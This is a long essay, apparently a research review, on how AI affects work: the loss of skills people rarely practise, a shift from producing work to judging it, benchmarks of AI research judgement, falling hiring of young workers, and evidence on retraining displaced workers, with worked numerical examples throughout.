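Someone who looked only at the system's performance would have seen nothing wrong until 2015. This is a serious weakness of performance as a test, because good results don't show whether anyone could manage without the machine. But the firm had seven years of faster and more accurate work before a difficult period of relearning. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not estimate the monetary value of either, so the firm may still have gained overall.

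The evidence comes mainly from 25 interviews with 16 people, only some of whom did this work, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills beforehand. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the task, so they had less to forget. They resemble the successors Bainbridge worried about.

### Keeping a skill in reserve

A reserve skill is one that people seldom use but need when the tool fails. Not every job requires one. As Bainbridge points out, a plant that can shut down cheaply and safely can do so automatically. If a failure leaves only a few seconds to respond, people are too slow, so the response has to be automatic as well. Reserve skills matter most when the work must continue and a person has time to help, as in an aircraft with faulty instruments.

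Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. People can learn how a plant generally behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic and therefore expensive one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than particular responses. The pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

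Practice on real work can harm the people the work is meant to serve. Suppose that switching AI off in a tenth of colonoscopies would keep doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate at 28.4 per cent instead of 22.4. The rate with AI is 34.1 per cent, so each practice procedure would lower the chance of finding an adenoma by 5.7 points, while the retained skill would raise it by 6.0 points in each procedure done during an AI breakdown. Practice would raise average detection, and so benefit patients as a group, only if breakdowns affected more than about 9 per cent of procedures. A tenth may also not be enough, since the Polish doctors worked without AI almost half the time and their detection still fell.

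A simulator spares patients this burden, but the employer has to pay for it, and may be reluctant to do so. Training costs money every year but helps the employer only if the machine fails, and by then the trained worker may have moved to a competitor. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people the least practice. Training for these systems is also the hardest to justify financially.

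It is cheaper to maintain a skill among a few specialists than to teach it to everyone. When the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, the public paid because the navy's ability to navigate is a public concern, but drivers who rely on satellite receivers didn't have to learn it. This approach works if the specialists keep practising and can reach the problem in time. A navigator on board can help a ship that has lost its satellite signal, but an expert on the ground may not be much help to a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall.

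The accounting firm had also tried to rely on a specialist. It had made one accountant responsible for keeping colleagues' knowledge up to date. The firm needed this specialist once it dropped the software, but the accountant disliked that decision and left over it soon afterwards. Two or three specialists would have been safer, though all of them might have had the same reason to leave.

The supplier's consultants were a second reserve, available partly because only one firm was in trouble. Suppose a supplier has four consultants, and each firm that loses the software needs one of them for two weeks. A single firm gets help at once, but if a fault hits 100 firms on the same day, the last will wait 48 weeks for a consultant.

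## Is AI shifting human work from producing to judging?

When software can draft a contract or write a program, somebody still has to decide what is wanted, check the result and take responsibility for it. Many people therefore expect workers to write, code and analyse less, and to specify, check and decide more. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, quote Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, advising programmers: "You still have to be in charge of aesthetics, judgment, taste, and oversight."

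A shift from producing to judging could be good for workers, since judgement is often the harder and better-paid part of a job. But most of the evidence for this shift comes from workers' descriptions of their own jobs. The largest study of what people did after getting an AI tool found that coding took up a larger share of their activity, and reviewing and organising a smaller share. By late 2026, an AI model had outperformed human experts at one kind of judgement, choosing which experiment to run next.

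### What programmers did with Copilot

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Its AI assistant, Copilot, at first mainly suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. When GitHub opened Copilot to the public in June 2022, most users had to pay, but people who ran the most popular open-source projects (software that anyone may use and change) got it free. GitHub ranked the projects by a secret formula and set a cut-off. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used two years of records on 187,489 developers to compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should have been much alike, because nobody outside GitHub knew the formula or could aim for the cut-off.

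Free access to an AI assistant raised coding's share of developers' activity on the site and lowered project management's share. In the first year, coding made up 44 per cent of the average developer's activity and project management 37 per cent. Project management involved a good deal of judging, because it included reviewing code that other people had submitted. Hoffmann and colleagues think that developers with an assistant had less need to solve problems with other people. In an interview for GitHub's *Inside the research*, Hoffmann said that the effects were strongest in the first year but persisted after two.

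This may not be evidence against a shift to judging, because Hoffmann and colleagues counted actions, such as uploading code or opening a bug report, rather than hours. Their economic model shows why the difference matters. A developer divides a fixed amount of effort between coding and management, and AI reduces the effort each coding action takes. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high if the developer can easily replace one activity with the other and low if more of one requires more of the other.

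Suppose the budget is 40 hours, the developer values both activities equally, and each action takes an hour. AI then cuts the time for a coding action to p hours. In the model, the time spent on management becomes

40 / (1 + p^(1 − σ)).

If AI halves the time for a coding action, so that p is 0.5, the model gives these results.

| Case | Hours coding | Hours managing | Coding's share of actions |
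|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50% |
| With AI, σ = 2 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 80% |
| With AI, σ = 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 67% |
| With AI, σ = 0.5 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 59% |

Coding's share of actions rises in all three cases, even when the developer spends more time managing than before. So GitHub's records could show a shift towards coding while developers were shifting their time towards managing. The records also leave out the work behind each coding action. A programmer who reads three suggestions, rejects two and repairs the third is recorded only as making one upload, although some of that work was judging.

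The tool was also an early one, and only 16 per cent of the top developers used it in the first year. Newer coding agents can carry out whole tasks. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, cites a controlled study in which agents took over much of the writing, setting up and debugging, and programmers increasingly reviewed the results. Hoffmann predicted in the GitHub interview that "AI incentivizes the activity for which it lowers the cost". That does not settle what people will do more of once AI does nearly all the coding.

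Some programmers may already be putting more effort into deciding what to build. Ye (2025) examined the open-source projects of American public companies and found that after Copilot's launch, senior developers became more productive at coding, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye argues that code became a weaker sign of ability once AI could help anyone write it, so juniors who wanted to impress employers turned to more creative work.

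### What employers ask for

Job advertisements cover many more occupations. In *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) searched for phrases in 157,552 English-language advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Mentions of "prompt engineering", "fine-tuning" and "model validation" rose sharply after 2021, while mentions of "data entry" and "manual coding" fell. Prompt engineering means writing instructions for an AI system, and model validation means checking that a model works, so the change looks like a move towards specifying and checking.

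But the trend may come partly from the choice of advertisements. Popa and colleagues combined twelve public datasets with an archive of humanitarian jobs, and these sources cover different countries, trades and years. One has general American advertisements from 2019, another has business-analyst jobs from 2024, and three consist entirely of AI jobs. If the AI collections are mostly recent, mentions of AI would rise even if no employer had changed its requirements. An advertisement also describes the worker an employer hopes to find, not necessarily the work that person ends up doing. And as with new job titles in the census, a new phrase may describe old work, since banks, for instance, were validating statistical models long before ChatGPT.

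*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence that workers move to other tasks. It estimates how exposed each task in an occupation was to AI, and finds that firms wanted fewer workers in occupations with high average exposure. Demand fell less where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

The same average exposure to AI can affect workers differently. For example, two jobs might each have five equal tasks. AI can do one task completely in the first job and none of the others, while in the second it can do a fifth of every task. Average exposure is 20 per cent in both, but the first worker can hand over one task and spend the time on the other four, whereas the second has no untouched task to move to. To check that AI caused the changes, Hampole and colleagues used firms' historical hiring links with universities, which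 presumably made AI staff easier for some firms to find. Total employment changed little, because the firms that adopted AI became more productive and needed more workers.

This finding indirectly supports the first premise of the compensation argument, that people redeploy the effort a tool frees, because it measures employers' demand for workers. It is weaker evidence of a shift to judging, since the remaining tasks could be anything the machine did badly, including lifting boxes or calming an angry customer. The data from Hampole and colleagues also run from 2010 to 2023, so they mostly cover AI that sorted and predicted, before systems that could write were common.

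### What workers report

Interviews and surveys from 2026 describe the shift in more detail, but none compares how people spent their hours before and after AI arrived.

Rajpal's position paper draws on unfinished interviews with freelancers. They say that clients now produce routine drafts with AI and hire people to correct them, for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators went through the same change earlier, when agencies began paying them a reduced rate to repair machine translations. Repairing a fluent but inaccurate translation can take more care than starting from scratch, so translators could end up doing harder work for less money. This evidence suggests that checking can require a lot of skill that buyers don't recognise. Rajpal expects the correction work to be temporary, because better models will make fewer mistakes.

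Recruiters who use AI seem to have kept the final decision but lost some of the judgement behind it. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. The interviewees generally believed they were in charge, but AI had often helped to define the qualifications for the job, written the scoring guide for interviews and summarised what candidates had said. A recruiter who chooses between candidates by reading these summaries is still judging, but on evidence the software has selected. The recruiters reported only small gains in efficiency. The study also found signs that recruiters were losing skill, especially junior ones, although a few had gained some. Because it relied on 22 volunteers, it cannot establish how common these effects are.

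Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a collaborator reported reshaping their tasks more, and felt more productive and satisfied. Those who saw it as a rival reported doing more to keep up their skills. Writers who strongly held both views reported being highly productive and doing a lot to keep up their skills, but they were less satisfied than those who saw AI only as a collaborator. Each writer answered the survey only once, so the results can't show whether their views of AI came before or after these differences. Seeing AI as a rival may make writers practise more, or writers who take pride in their craft may be more likely to see it as one.

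### Could AI spread expert judgement to more people?

A hopeful version of the claim is that AI will let more people do the judging. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, distinguishes following a procedure from expert judgement, which means adapting the procedure to a particular case. Computers took over routine work and made information easier to get, which mainly helped the doctors, lawyers and managers who made the decisions.

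Autor thinks AI could reverse this concentration of decision-making. Because AI can combine rules with something like experience, it could help people with some relevant training make decisions now reserved for an elite, in areas such as medical care, legal documents, software and university teaching. Autor presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and expects it to work only for people with foundational training, much as a nail gun saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a home hobbyist.

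One objection to Autor's argument follows from his own point that expertise earns a premium only while it is scarce. If AI lets many more people do expert work, the price of that work should fall.

In an invented example, ten lawyers each draft ten contracts a month at $1,000 a contract, so each earns $10,000. AI then allows twenty paralegals, who had been earning $3,000 a month, to draft contracts equally well. The price falls to $400, at which customers want 300 contracts a month. Each of the thirty people now drafts ten contracts and earns $4,000. The paralegals' pay has risen by a third, the lawyers' has fallen by 60 per cent, and customers get three times as many contracts for 20 per cent more money. But if customers want only 200 contracts at the new price, average pay is $2,667, and the paralegals are worse off too.

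Autor might accept lower pay for lawyers, since he objects to how far computers concentrated income at the top. A bigger problem is that the paralegals' gain depends on their training staying scarce. If AI improves until people with no legal training can draft the contracts, the paralegals lose their advantage too. Rajpal's freelancers may already be in this position, because clients seem to assume that almost anyone can correct a draft.

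### An AI system that chooses better experiments

Autor's proposal assumes that AI will advise people and that people will keep making the decisions. People often expect this because taste, the ability to tell what is good or worth doing, seems uniquely human. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and some AI critics agree that nobody can teach taste to a machine.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this belief in *TasteVal*. They divide research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and their benchmark covers the last two with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours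 on a powerful AI chip or five days have passed. Because everyone has the same coding agent, differences in score should come mainly from deciding what to try and what to conclude, which is close to what people mean by specifying and judging.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt on each became the human standard. The main measure compares how much chip time each side needed to reach the same score:

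compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed about 17 hours to match a score that took the best expert 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, partly because a model's results often varied enormously between problems. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of the time taken, had doubled only about every 15 months.

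The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much scores varied by chance between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Claude model, rarely repeated a run to check. The models also did worse when they had to work out what counted as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance with so few problems, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores.

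Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final solutions, along with the experts' solutions. It found no truly new component in either group. Most of the experts' solutions combined existing methods, and 8 per cent changed a method substantially.

Models may be weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time, while the best model tested, Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. The test measures agreement with experts, but nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right.

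TasteVal makes it hard to argue that judgement in general will stay with people because machines can't do it. Designing an experiment and deciding what to try next would ordinarily count as skilled judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test an expert working with Opus 5.5, and the pair might do better than either alone. But in the pooled experiments described earlier, adding a person made the results worse when the AI was the better of the two.

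People may keep some of this work for reasons other than ability. Rousse and Scapini argue that a person has to vouch for what an AI system produces and answer for it when it goes wrong, including by making amends and restoring trust. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't ensure that the person judges the output. For example, the accountants whose software worked for seven years were legally responsible for its reports but submitted them without checking.

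Customers may also want a person to do the work even when a machine would do it better. Someone who goes to a therapist to be understood by another human being may not care that a machine gives better advice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists therapists and social workers among the jobs that people could do from home but that have little exposure to AI. This preference does not protect work such as choosing the settings for an experiment, because few people care who does it.

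### Learning to judge without having produced

Even if people still judge the work, they have to learn how, and until now they have mostly learned by producing it themselves. Rousse and Scapini call the new skill "orchestration expertise", the ability to guide, assess and answer for work delegated to AI. It requires judgement, which they describe as seeing what a given situation calls for and understanding why. It also requires discernment, the ability to tell good work from passable work and excellent work from good.

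Rousse and Scapini rely on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which novices follow explicit rules and experts, after long experience, see what to do without working it out. A veteran nurse, for example, may notice a change in a patient's breathing or colour before the monitors show a problem. Rousse and Scapini compare generative AI to an elevator that carries a novice straight to the upper floors, where the novice may not know what to do.

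Rousse and Scapini describe how one of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song in an afternoon, using ChatGPT for the words and another AI system for the music. A friend asked whether she had learned anything. Rousse and Scapini think she had, because she learned to tell when the words failed to express what she wanted. That seems right, but she was the authority on what she wanted. Someone who checks a tax return or a bridge design has to apply a standard that does not depend on their wishes, and a serious mistake may look normal.

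People can sometimes judge work well without having produced any themselves. Many respected film critics have never directed a film, but they have seen thousands and can argue about them with other critics, and their mistakes do little damage. Programmers may depend more on practice in writing code, since in the trial of 52 engineers the group with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors.

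The answer may depend on what expertise is. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, a critic of the Dreyfus model, argues that experts rely on remembered patterns and on searching ahead through possible moves. If so, beginners might acquire some of the patterns by studying many finished examples and learning which ones failed. Rousse and Scapini reject Gobet's criticisms and expect judgement to need direct experience. They propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which beginners use AI under a human mentor who makes sure that they build judgement. Their argument is philosophical, with illustrative cases, and they have not tested the apprenticeship. They also worry that AI may remove the junior jobs in which it would take place.

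### Fewer jobs for beginners

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on those junior jobs. They used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

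The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do a task for them. Where people used AI more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the codified knowledge that beginners bring from courses and textbooks, while making the tacit knowledge that comes from practice more useful. In their data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern for young people is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for how many workers have degrees.

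They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, but only 9 points more after adjusting for education. It isn't clear which figure is better, because AI may harm graduates' prospects precisely by replacing what they learned at college. Exposed occupations had also done unusually well early in the pandemic and were losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in a large government survey.

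Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study is flawed. One rival explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their estimate barely changes when they adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain.

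The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, as in the American data, but it found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Firms in Canada also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market may explain much of the decline there.

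These figures don't measure whether beginners are learning to judge. A firm might hire fewer of them and train each one better. But if firms do train fewer people, the shortage of experienced staff will take a long time to appear. In a hypothetical profession that hires 100 beginners a year, half become seniors after five years and then work for another 25, so there are 1,250 seniors at any time. If hiring falls by 19 per cent and firms still promote half, the number of seniors stays the same for five years, is down by less than 4 per cent after ten, and is down by the full 19 per cent after thirty. Firms could avoid the shortage by promoting 62 per cent of beginners instead of half, provided that the extra people had learned enough to do the job.

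## Do the workers who lose a skill learn the new one?

The average skill in an occupation can rise even if nobody in it learns anything, because newcomers who already have the new skill can replace people who had only the old one. In a hypothetical office, ten clerks each earn $20 an hour. After new software arrives, four leave for other work at $15, and the six who stay earn $19. The firm then hires six people who know the software, at $25. The office now has twelve clerks earning $22 on average, 10 per cent more than before, but all ten original clerks earn less. Average years of schooling or test scores can rise in the same way.

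Census counts of jobs cannot rule this out. Finding out what happened to the original clerks requires records that begin before the technology arrives and continue after people change jobs. An American study and a German one use such records and reach different conclusions.

### When expertise goes out of date

In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues identified breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. They compared the text of these patents with job descriptions to measure how close each patent was to the tasks of each occupation. They used GPT-4 to sort the tasks into routine and non-routine. They classed technology close to an occupation's routine tasks as labour-saving, because it can probably do them, and technology close to its non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting, because it should help workers do them.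 They then followed individual workers' earnings in US Social Security records from 1978 to 2016.

The table shows the estimated effect of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile.

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
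| Newcomers' earnings, relative to what similar workers there had earned | No clear change | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Labour-augmenting technology had much the same effect as the software in the invented office. Employers spent more on the occupation, mainly because they employed more people in it. Newcomers did well, but existing workers fared worse.

Kogan and colleagues explain this by supposing that part of a worker's expertise is useful only with one generation of technology. If so, the people who were best at the old methods should lose most when labour-augmenting technology arrives, and they did. Workers in the top 5 per cent of pay for their occupation and industry lost 4.6 per cent, while those paid less than the median for their job lost almost nothing. Workers aged 25 to 35 also lost almost nothing, while those aged 45 to 55 did about 1.5 percentage points worse than them. Graduates lost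 about half a percentage point more than other workers. Labour-saving technology, by contrast, hurt people of every age, education and pay level by similar amounts.

The best-paid workers' losses do not seem to come only from the tendency of unusually high pay to fall back. The researchers compared people with similar past earnings, and the pattern remained when they ranked workers by two years' pay instead of one. They also predicted each industry's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, to rule out conditions in the occupation itself as the cause. With this method, the average loss from labour-augmenting technology was too uncertain to distinguish from chance, but the differences by age and pay remained. However, nobody tested these workers' skills. Employers may have stopped valuing what the best-paid staff knew, or they may have used a new system as an occasion to get rid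 of expensive people.

A small average fall in earnings can come from very large losses among a few workers. Kogan and colleagues counted people as having lost a job if they changed employer within five years and their earnings growth was in the bottom fifth. Their earnings fell by an average of roughly 60 per cent. High exposure to labour-saving technology raised the chance of such a loss by only 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17 per cent, but this accounts for around half of the average fall in earnings. For the best-paid workers facing labour-augmenting technology, the chance rose by 3.8 points. In the economic model in *Winners and Losers* (Green, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), innovation also concentrates the risk of loss on high earners, while giving lower earners more chance to move up.

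All of these figures compare exposed workers with similar people in less exposed jobs, so a 2 per cent loss may mean a smaller rise rather than a cut. They also leave out a benefit that exposed workers share with their colleagues. When an industry produced more of either kind of technology, its productivity rose, and so did its workers' earnings after the researchers allowed for each person's own exposure. A worker could therefore fall behind less exposed colleagues and still earn more than if the industry had not produced more of the technology.

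### Moving up inside German firms

Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2023), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, found a gentler outcome in West Germany between 1992 and 2010. They matched a survey of firms with the social security records of everyone who had worked there. They measured change by counting four kinds of reorganisation: delegating decisions, introducing teamwork, setting up profit centres, and merging or restructuring departments. This count does not measure technology directly, though firms that reorganised more also tended to invest more in information technology.

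Reorganisation reduced a firm's share of routine jobs. For every 1,000 people who had held a routine job before it, each additional kind of reorganisation changed their later situation by about this much.

| Situation | After three years | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| In a routine occupation | −2.2 | −4.9 |
| In an abstract occupation, such as technician | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| In a manual occupation | +0.4 | +1.6 |
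| Employed at all | −0.3 | −1.5 |

Battisti and colleagues stress that most of the people who left routine work within three years moved up, three-quarters of them without changing employer. A warehouse worker might become a technician or a data processing specialist. On average, neither employment nor earnings fell detectably. This is good evidence that a routine job can disappear without ruining the person who held it.

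The finding is weaker evidence that firms retrain routine workers on a large scale. About 29 in every 1,000 routine workers moved into abstract work over any three years, and one more kind of reorganisation raised that number by only about a twentieth. After six years, nearly as many extra people had moved down into manual work as had moved up into abstract work. The wages of those who moved up grew by 3.7 per cent over three years, against 2.3 per cent for those who stayed in routine work. That is a small step towards the average pay in abstract jobs, which was about a third higher.

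Older workers fared worse. Reorganisation still led some routine workers aged 50 to 54 to move up, but it had no clear effect on moves into abstract work among those aged 55 to 59. In the older group, each kind of reorganisation left about 13 more people in every 1,000 without a job three years later. Most never returned to work, so they had probably retired early. The records don't show how many wanted to leave. Workers over 55 in abstract jobs left at almost the same rate, and so did those with university degrees, which suggests that having few working years left mattered more than a lack of education.

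Firms also gave more training when they reorganised, but mostly to people who already had qualifications. Over three years, firms trained on average about 23 per cent of their graduates and 8 per cent of workers with no qualification beyond school. Each kind of reorganisation raised these shares by 3.0 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. Routine workers were more likely to move up if their firm recognised a union or had many apprentices before the change, presumably because firms with many apprentices already knew how to teach.

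The American and German results could both be right. A firm that merges two departments may still need most of what its staff know, but a breakthrough in an occupation's core technology can make some expertise obsolete in every firm at once. German training institutions may also have helped, but location does not explain everything, because other European findings are mixed. Kogan and colleagues cite Humlum (2019) and Bessen and colleagues (2023), who found that automation harmed production workers, especially older ones. They also cite Dauth and colleagues (2021), who found that automation raised the earnings of existing workers and harmed new entrants, the reverse of the pattern for labour-augmenting technology in America.

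### What training programmes achieve

A person who has already lost a job cannot move up inside the firm and may need outside help. Governments offer training, help with job search and subsidised work, which economists call active labour market programmes. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined the results of more than 200 studies of these programmes. The average effect was close to zero in the short run but became more positive two to three years after a programme ended. The gains were larger for programmes that built skills, so an evaluation that stops after six months is likely to undervalue training.

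The programmes also helped women and the long-term unemployed more than other participants. An experienced worker whose trade has just lost its value may have little in common with someone who has been out of work for years, so the average effect may not show how well reskilling works for experienced workers.

Some of the best results come from programmes that train people for well-paid openings in a particular industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers in the United States. Providers screened applicants, taught them an occupation and "soft" skills such as working with others, and gave them practical support. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent, and the gains persisted. One of these programmes, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people with four providers in Tulsa, New York City and north-east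 Ohio (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019, *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*). Its participants earned more mainly because they got into better-paid occupations and industries, not just because more of them found work.

Screening limits how far these results apply. A random draw among suitable applicants fairly tests what a programme does for them, but it reveals little about the people the provider turned away. Suppose a programme admits one applicant in five and raises their earnings by 20 per cent. If all applicants start with similar earnings and the others gain nothing, the average gain across all applicants is 4 per cent. The programmes also recruited people because their pay was low, whether or not they had lost a skill.

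Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, is closer to the case of a worker with an obsolete skill. It combines retraining with longer unemployment benefits. Investigators decide which groups of workers qualify, and some approve more cases than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict investigators to compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Displaced workers can evidently gain from such a programme, but an estimate that assumes the gain lasts until retirement would exaggerate its value.

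### Retraining people from jobs exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of retraining and AI. It began with records of more than 1.6 million spells of training in the main American public training programme between 2012 and 2023. The researchers matched each trainee with a similar jobseeker who had received only help with job search. They counted an occupation as highly exposed to AI if machine learning could do an above-average amount of its work. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were common examples among the trainees.

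Trainees from highly exposed jobs went on to earn about $1,470 more per quarter, in 2010 dollars, than the workers they were matched with. This gain was about 14 per cent of their earnings, but roughly 25 per cent smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed jobs. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040 per quarter, 29 per cent less than the average for trainees from highly exposed jobs.

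The second result suggests that people from exposed jobs did better, on average, by moving away from work that machines might do. It does not mean that learning to use AI pays badly, because the study classifies the occupation that people trained for, not what they learned. Someone who trained as an office clerk in 2014 would count as choosing AI-intensive work.

Hyman and colleagues also describe between 25 and 40 per cent of occupations as "AI retrainable", meaning that people who left them tended to move into work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI. On their main measure, 26 to 28 per cent of individual trainees both earned more than their match and worked in a more exposed job. That is hardly more than the 25 per cent or so expected if training made no difference, since each trainee would then have about an even chance of each outcome.

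There are other reasons for caution. Caseworkers helped decide who got training and may have favoured people with better prospects, although trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand. Only 22 per cent of the training records included the occupations needed for the study. The earnings records stop three quarters after training, too soon to show whether the gains fade as they did for workers displaced by trade.

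In a revised version of the study, with data extended to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to new courses in skills that complement AI. The earlier version instead emphasised the shortage of workers in those years, when employers had to consider people they would normally pass over. If the shortage was an important cause, the same training may help less in a weak job market, although Card and colleagues found that programmes were more likely to help in a recession.

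There is much less evidence on teaching people to work with AI. Hyman and colleagues cite a survey in which firms that had adopted AI were retraining staff faster than they were changing staff numbers, but this doesn't show what anyone learned. The consultants' training in ChatGPT had no detectable benefit once they worked without the tool.

Governments have mostly issued guidance and proposed laws, whose effects on earnings will take years to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* describes guidance from August 2025 that encouraged states to spend federal training money on AI skills, and a framework for AI literacy from February 2026. In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, which would create a national board to support training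 in response to AI.

The House Appropriations Committee has backed a bill that would cut the main federal training grants by 62 per cent, according to NAWB's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS-Education Bill*. The bill would largely spare the programme for laid-off workers but almost eliminate the one for other adults, which accounted for 57 per cent of the training spells that Hyman and colleagues began with.

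Help may matter most for a fairly small group of workers. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* ranks occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, it places 23.9 million in the half better able to cope, and it identifies 3.3 million who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to cope. But the index is a prediction and doesn't record what happened to these workers. Someone who can manage a change of job may also be unable to learn an equally valuable skill. For example, the well-paid specialists who lost most in the American earnings records might have scored well on the index.

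### Who pays for the new skill?

A firm that trains a worker can lose the benefit when the worker leaves. Suppose training costs an employer $10,000 and makes the worker $4,000 a year more productive. If the skill is just as useful elsewhere, a rival that paid nothing for the training can offer the worker up to $4,000 a year more. The first employer must then match the offer or lose the worker, and matching the full $4,000 leaves nothing to recover the $10,000. Employers therefore have the most reason to teach skills that are useful only to them, while workers worried about losing their jobs need skills that other employers want.

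An earlier version of the review by Katz and colleagues suggests that employers probably provide too little training in transferable skills because they risk losing trained staff to competitors, and that the sector programmes succeeded partly by providing it. The same risk led the bank to raise its exceptions clerks' pay.

Many firms train people anyway. Changing jobs is difficult, and rivals cannot easily see what someone has learned, so the firm that pays for training usually keeps part of the gain. Collective wage agreements may also help, because a rival bound by the same agreement has less room to offer higher pay. That could be one reason routine workers in unionised German firms moved up more often, though Battisti and colleagues also point out that German unions run subsidised courses.

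Workers could pay for their own training, but the largest cost is often the wages they give up while they learn. Whether it is worth it depends on how long they will be able to use the skill. Ignoring interest and taxes,

net gain = yearly gain × years of use − cost.

A worker benefits from a new skill until they retire or the skill loses its value, whichever comes first. If a worker gives up $20,000 in wages and pays $5,000 in fees to train, then earns $4,000 a year more, the training takes $25,000 / $4,000, or a little over six years, to pay for itself.

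| Age after training | Years until retirement at 65 | Years the skill keeps its value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30 | 30 | $95,000 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | −$5,000 |
| 60 | 5 | 30 | −$5,000 |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | −$13,000 |

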